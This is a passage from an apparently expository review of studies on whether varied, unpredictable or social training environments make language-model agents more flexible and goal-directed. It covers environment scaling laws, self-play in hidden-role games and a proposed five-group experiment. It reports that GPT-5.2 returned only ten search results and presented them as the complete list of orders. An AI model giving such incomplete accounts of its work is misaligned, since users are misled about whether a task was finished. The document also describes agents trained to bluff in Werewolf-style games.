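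Ignoring irrelevant details is a form of selective attention, so the experiment is somewhat relevant to executive control. It has little relevance to whether unpredictability favours planning, because the added details never affected what the model should do. Making the plans harder would have been a better test, but the researchers couldn't easily do this without changing the rest of the environment.

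Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, also trained a model in a single environment, but their model improved on tests outside it too. The environment simulates the customer support desk of a company that sells computer parts, with more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and policies, and 23 tools for working with them. They trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model than Llama-3.1-8B, in a single pass over 1,000 tasks. Its success rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8% on 150 new tasks from the same environment, from 68.7% to 76.1% on a separate test of customer service, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks involving 32 kinds of software.

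Mehta and colleagues attribute the result to the quality, variety and realism of the environment, which their company, Surge AI, makes. They didn't train the model in a worse version for comparison, so they can't tell which of these helped. Their claim about realism conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results. Simpler explanations are that a large model loses less of its existing ability when it learns something new, or that two of the tests resembled the training.

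Some of the results do concern goal-directedness. Mehta and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5.2, to find every order for a product in November. The search tool returned at most ten results at a time, a limit the model had set itself. The model got ten orders, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. A person who cared about the answer would have searched again. On Toolathlon, the trained GLM 4.6 took 33.2 turns per task instead of 27.9, and solved 17.6% of the tasks in all three of its attempts instead of 9.3%. We would expect this if the model had become more persistent, but it could also have become better at using tools. Everitt and colleagues tested abilities separately, but nobody did so here.

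### More environments with the same amount of training

In May 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues wrote in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that researchers still build environments largely by trial and error. The poorly understood questions they listed include how the number, variety and complexity of environments affect what agents learn, which environments agents can learn from at all, and which ones develop particular abilities, such as long-term memory or planning. Researchers have since made progress on the effects of number and variety.

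A month earlier, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Agent-World* that training in more environments brought a large benefit. Their system built 1,978 environments by searching the web for data and writing software tools to use it. They trained models in 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or all of these environments. The average score across four kinds of test rose from 18.4% with none to 38.5% with all of them. Web search improved most, from 7% to 47%. Most of the overall gain came by 500 environments, and later additions helped less. However, they do not say in the main text whether every model trained for equally long, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice.

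He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, controlled for this. They increased the number of environments or the number of tasks up to 32-fold, while the total number of practice attempts and of updates to the model stayed the same. A model with more environments therefore had less practice in each. In a third series, they increased the number of attempts at the same tasks, which did add training. They then fitted the results to a curve:

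L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so it falls as the model improves. D is whatever the researchers increased, and K is a constant. L∞ is the part of L that would remain however much D increased, and a larger α means faster improvement. The last two columns follow from the fitted values of α for one model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics and coding.

| What increases | α | Removable loss left after doubling | Left after a 32-fold increase |
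|---|---|---|---|
| Different environments | 0.41 | 75% | 24% |
| Different tasks | 0.26 | 84% | 41% |
| Repeated attempts | 0.11 | 93% | 68% |

New environments helped most and repetition least in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject that the team tried. When the model had only a few environments, adding tasks hardly helped.

He, Chen and colleagues define an environment by its tools and rules, much as Zhang and colleagues do. New content under the same rules does not count as a new environment, and it did little for the model (α of 0.07). New worlds, such as a different app, had an α of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for new rules within the same world, which was about the same as for new tasks. This supports Zhang and colleagues' case for building new environments.

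This is the best evidence so far that variety improves transfer for reasons other than extra training. He, Chen and colleagues claim only that the order of the exponents is general, not their values. Even the order may not hold everywhere, since *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no such law holds for arbitrary environments, partly because a learner's changing behaviour changes the data it learns from.

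The researchers measured success on tests, not goal-directedness, and they did not vary unpredictability. Each environment could be perfectly regular, so a model trained in 256 of them might have learned 256 routines, along with whatever carried over to new ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a study called AutoEnv that comes closer to testing the effect of unpredictability. The more the rules varied across its environments, the further the best single strategy fell behind the best strategy for each environment. This matches the booking-agent example, but it does not show that training in such environments produces agents that adapt.

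Variety is also different from difficulty. *POSEIDON* (2026) reports on agents that do scientific work in environments made from collections of computer code. For the same number of practice attempts, models improved more when the code came from more sources. Task difficulty had no effect on how useful the tasks were for training, though the range tested was narrow. If this holds more widely, making an environment more varied improves training, but making it harsher does not.

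Varied training may also make it harder for agents to learn one new set of tasks after another, which is called continual learning. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers varied one feature of the same world at a time, such as its layout. Agents trained on more variants did better on ones they had never seen, but the variety made continual learning harder. This is a problem for open-endedness research, because the same training might improve an agent's ability to generalize while making it worse at lifelong learning.

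### Other players as the source of variety

In the social version of the claim, other agents provide the variety. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested this with games such as Werewolves, in which a few players secretly belong to another side and the majority have to find them by talking and voting. A small model, Qwen3-4B, first learned to imitate winning players and was then trained by reinforcement learning on three of these games, with a reward only for winning. It played against a stronger model, Gemma-3-27B, and its win rate rose from 33% before training to 57% after imitation and 81% after reinforcement learning. On three similar games it had never played, its win rates were 39%, 40% and 54%.

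The training also helped the model against an unfamiliar opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, but on only one of the two sides. The table covers all six games.

| Side and opponent | Win rate after imitation (%) | Win rate after reinforcement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, against the training opponent | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Majority, against the unfamiliar opponent | 40.8 | 57.2 |
| Hidden side, against the training opponent | 51.9 | 74.4 |
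| Hidden side, against the unfamiliar opponent | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The model learned to find hidden players in a way that worked against both Gemma and Qwen3.8. Its hiding improved a great deal against Gemma but not at all against Qwen3.8, probably because it had learned Gemma's habits, like the guesser in matching pennies. Training against an opponent that doesn't change its habits rewards this kind of narrow skill.

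The gains on new games were also unreliable. A second run with the same method reached 51.4% after 60 rounds of training but fell to 38.1% by round 180, no better than the untrained model. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training averaged 45.8%. Longer training often led to formulaic messages and rigid habits rather than flexible behaviour. In a wider tournament of 17 games, the improvement came mainly from the hidden-role games, with no significant change in bluffing games or games of social strategy. The advantage of larger groups among lemurs was similarly narrow.

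Over longer training, the best and steadiest results came from a model that played a single seat, with unchanging teammates and an unchanging opponent. Self-play, in which one model played both sides, raised the win rate on the training games to 68.6% within 40 rounds against Gemma, which the model had not met in training. But if social life is so demanding because rivals keep improving, models should have gained most from self-play.

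Other results on self-play are mixed. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that models which played two-player games against themselves improved by up to 10% on tests of academic reasoning, without any practice on those subjects. The gain depended on a change to the training method, without which the models stopped reasoning step by step after 200 rounds. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that ordinary self-play teaches tricks that work only in one game, and reports better results in mathematics after changing the reward to favour reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. One team in the competition described in *MINDGAMES* (2026) abandoned self-play because its model, first trained to imitate simple examples, got steadily worse. The team attributed this partly to rewards that seldom reflected single decisions and to an opponent that kept changing.

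A wider range of social situations may help models less than expected. *SocialGym* (2026) introduced the 22 games that He, Li and colleagues used. In its experiments, models reflected on games they had played against themselves and then played again, without further training. Some models got better at some games, but reflecting on several games together gave no consistent benefit.

### Model size, computing power and rewards

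He, Li and colleagues repeated their training with models of three sizes, with about 1.7, 4 and 32 billion adjustable connections. After training, all three won 81% or 82% of the games they had trained on. On new games, the smallest won 37%, the middle one 54% and the largest 56%. The largest had won 46% of the new games before this training, more than the smallest did afterwards. The same environments therefore produced different amounts of transfer depending on the model.

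This makes it hard to learn anything about environments by comparing the best commercial systems. In Dong and colleagues' results, a model with 14 billion connections scored 13.3% on MCP-Mark, a difficult test of tool use, after training in nearly 2,000 environments. GPT-5.2 scored 53.1% in its high reasoning setting. It may have done better because OpenAI trained it in richer environments, but its size, its earlier training on text, or the computing power behind it could also explain the gap. Unless a company discloses how it trained a system, we can't tell how the system acquired the ability to succeed in an unfamiliar world.

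Computing power is a problem even when everything else is public. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple law that some researchers use for its effect:

R(C) = R₀ + B × log(C / C₀)

R is performance, C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and the other terms are constants. Suppose every doubling of C adds four points. If a team doubles the number of environments, trains for twice as long to cover them and gains four points, the extra environments contributed nothing. The law predicted results in mathematics well up to about twice the computing power on which it was fitted, but was less reliable for coding and planning. Researchers interested in planning therefore have to keep computing power equal, as He, Chen and colleagues did when they compared environments and tasks, rather than calculate its effect and subtract it.

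Those researchers also compared rewarding the final result with rewarding intermediate steps. Rewarding the steps made each repeated attempt worth 1.4 to 2.1 times as much but did not change the exponents for environments or tasks, which supports their main result somewhat. Rewards might still affect goal-directedness more than they affect transfer. Mehta and colleagues rewarded GLM 4.6 for the share of requirements it met, so an answer that met eight out of ten earned 80% of the reward. With a reward only for finished work, the same answer would earn nothing, and the model would lose much more reward by stopping early. That change alone might make a model more persistent in the same environment.

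A model's earlier training also affects the results. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement training on the box puzzle reduced success in the shop by 56% in a model that had not first studied examples of shopping and other tasks, but by 11% in one that had. A difference this large could easily hide an effect of the environment or be mistaken for one.

### An experiment that would isolate richness

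A better experiment would train identical copies of one model with the same number of attempts, computing power and reward, on tasks of similar difficulty, and vary only the environment.

Researchers would first need a good way to tell whether two environments differ. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that most measures of variety capture superficial features, such as how tasks are worded, and may miss differences in what a model learns. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing what happens when an agent acts the same way in both environments. They define the distance between the environments as the largest difference that any way of acting would produce. Two shopping sites that differ only in colour would be close together, while a site that confirms orders at once would be far from one that sometimes cancels them overnight.

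The experiment also has to separate variety from unpredictability, which could be done with five groups:

| Group | Environments | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One | Explained at the start |
| Varied | Many | Explained at the start |
| Unexplained | Many | The model has to discover them |
| Shifting | Many | They change now and then during an attempt, and the model has to notice |
| Random | Many | They change at every step |

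If variety alone makes models flexible, the "varied" group should do as well as the "unexplained" and "shifting" groups in new environments with unexplained rules. If flexible control comes from having to work things out, the "varied" group should do worse. The "random" group should gain little, like the ten-choice learner when conditions change at random. Researchers could test the social version by adding opponents, some with fixed habits and others that keep learning.

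The researchers would test each group on its training tasks, in new environments, and for goal-directedness. To test goal-directedness, they would have to measure the models' separate abilities both before and after training. Suppose that acting at random scores 0, and that before training a model's abilities would let it score 50, but it scores 30. Its goal-directedness is 30/50, or 0.6. If its abilities would let it score 80 after training and it scores 48, its performance has risen by 60%, but its goal-directedness is still 0.6. If it scored 72 instead, its goal-directedness would have risen to 0.9, and the training would have made it more agentic in this sense.

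The researchers would also need many runs per group. When He, Li and colleagues trained the same model twice by the same method, its win rates on new games differed by 16 points, so a five-point gap between two single runs would be very weak evidence that the groups differ. Some groups might fail to learn anything, especially those with changing rules, and the researchers would have to make those environments easier without making them more predictable.

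Repeating the experiment with a network without memory, like those of the POET walkers, would test Tomasello's point about architecture, since such a network could not detect that a rule had changed. If shifting rules improved only the models with memory, the environment would have produced flexible control only where the architecture already allowed it.
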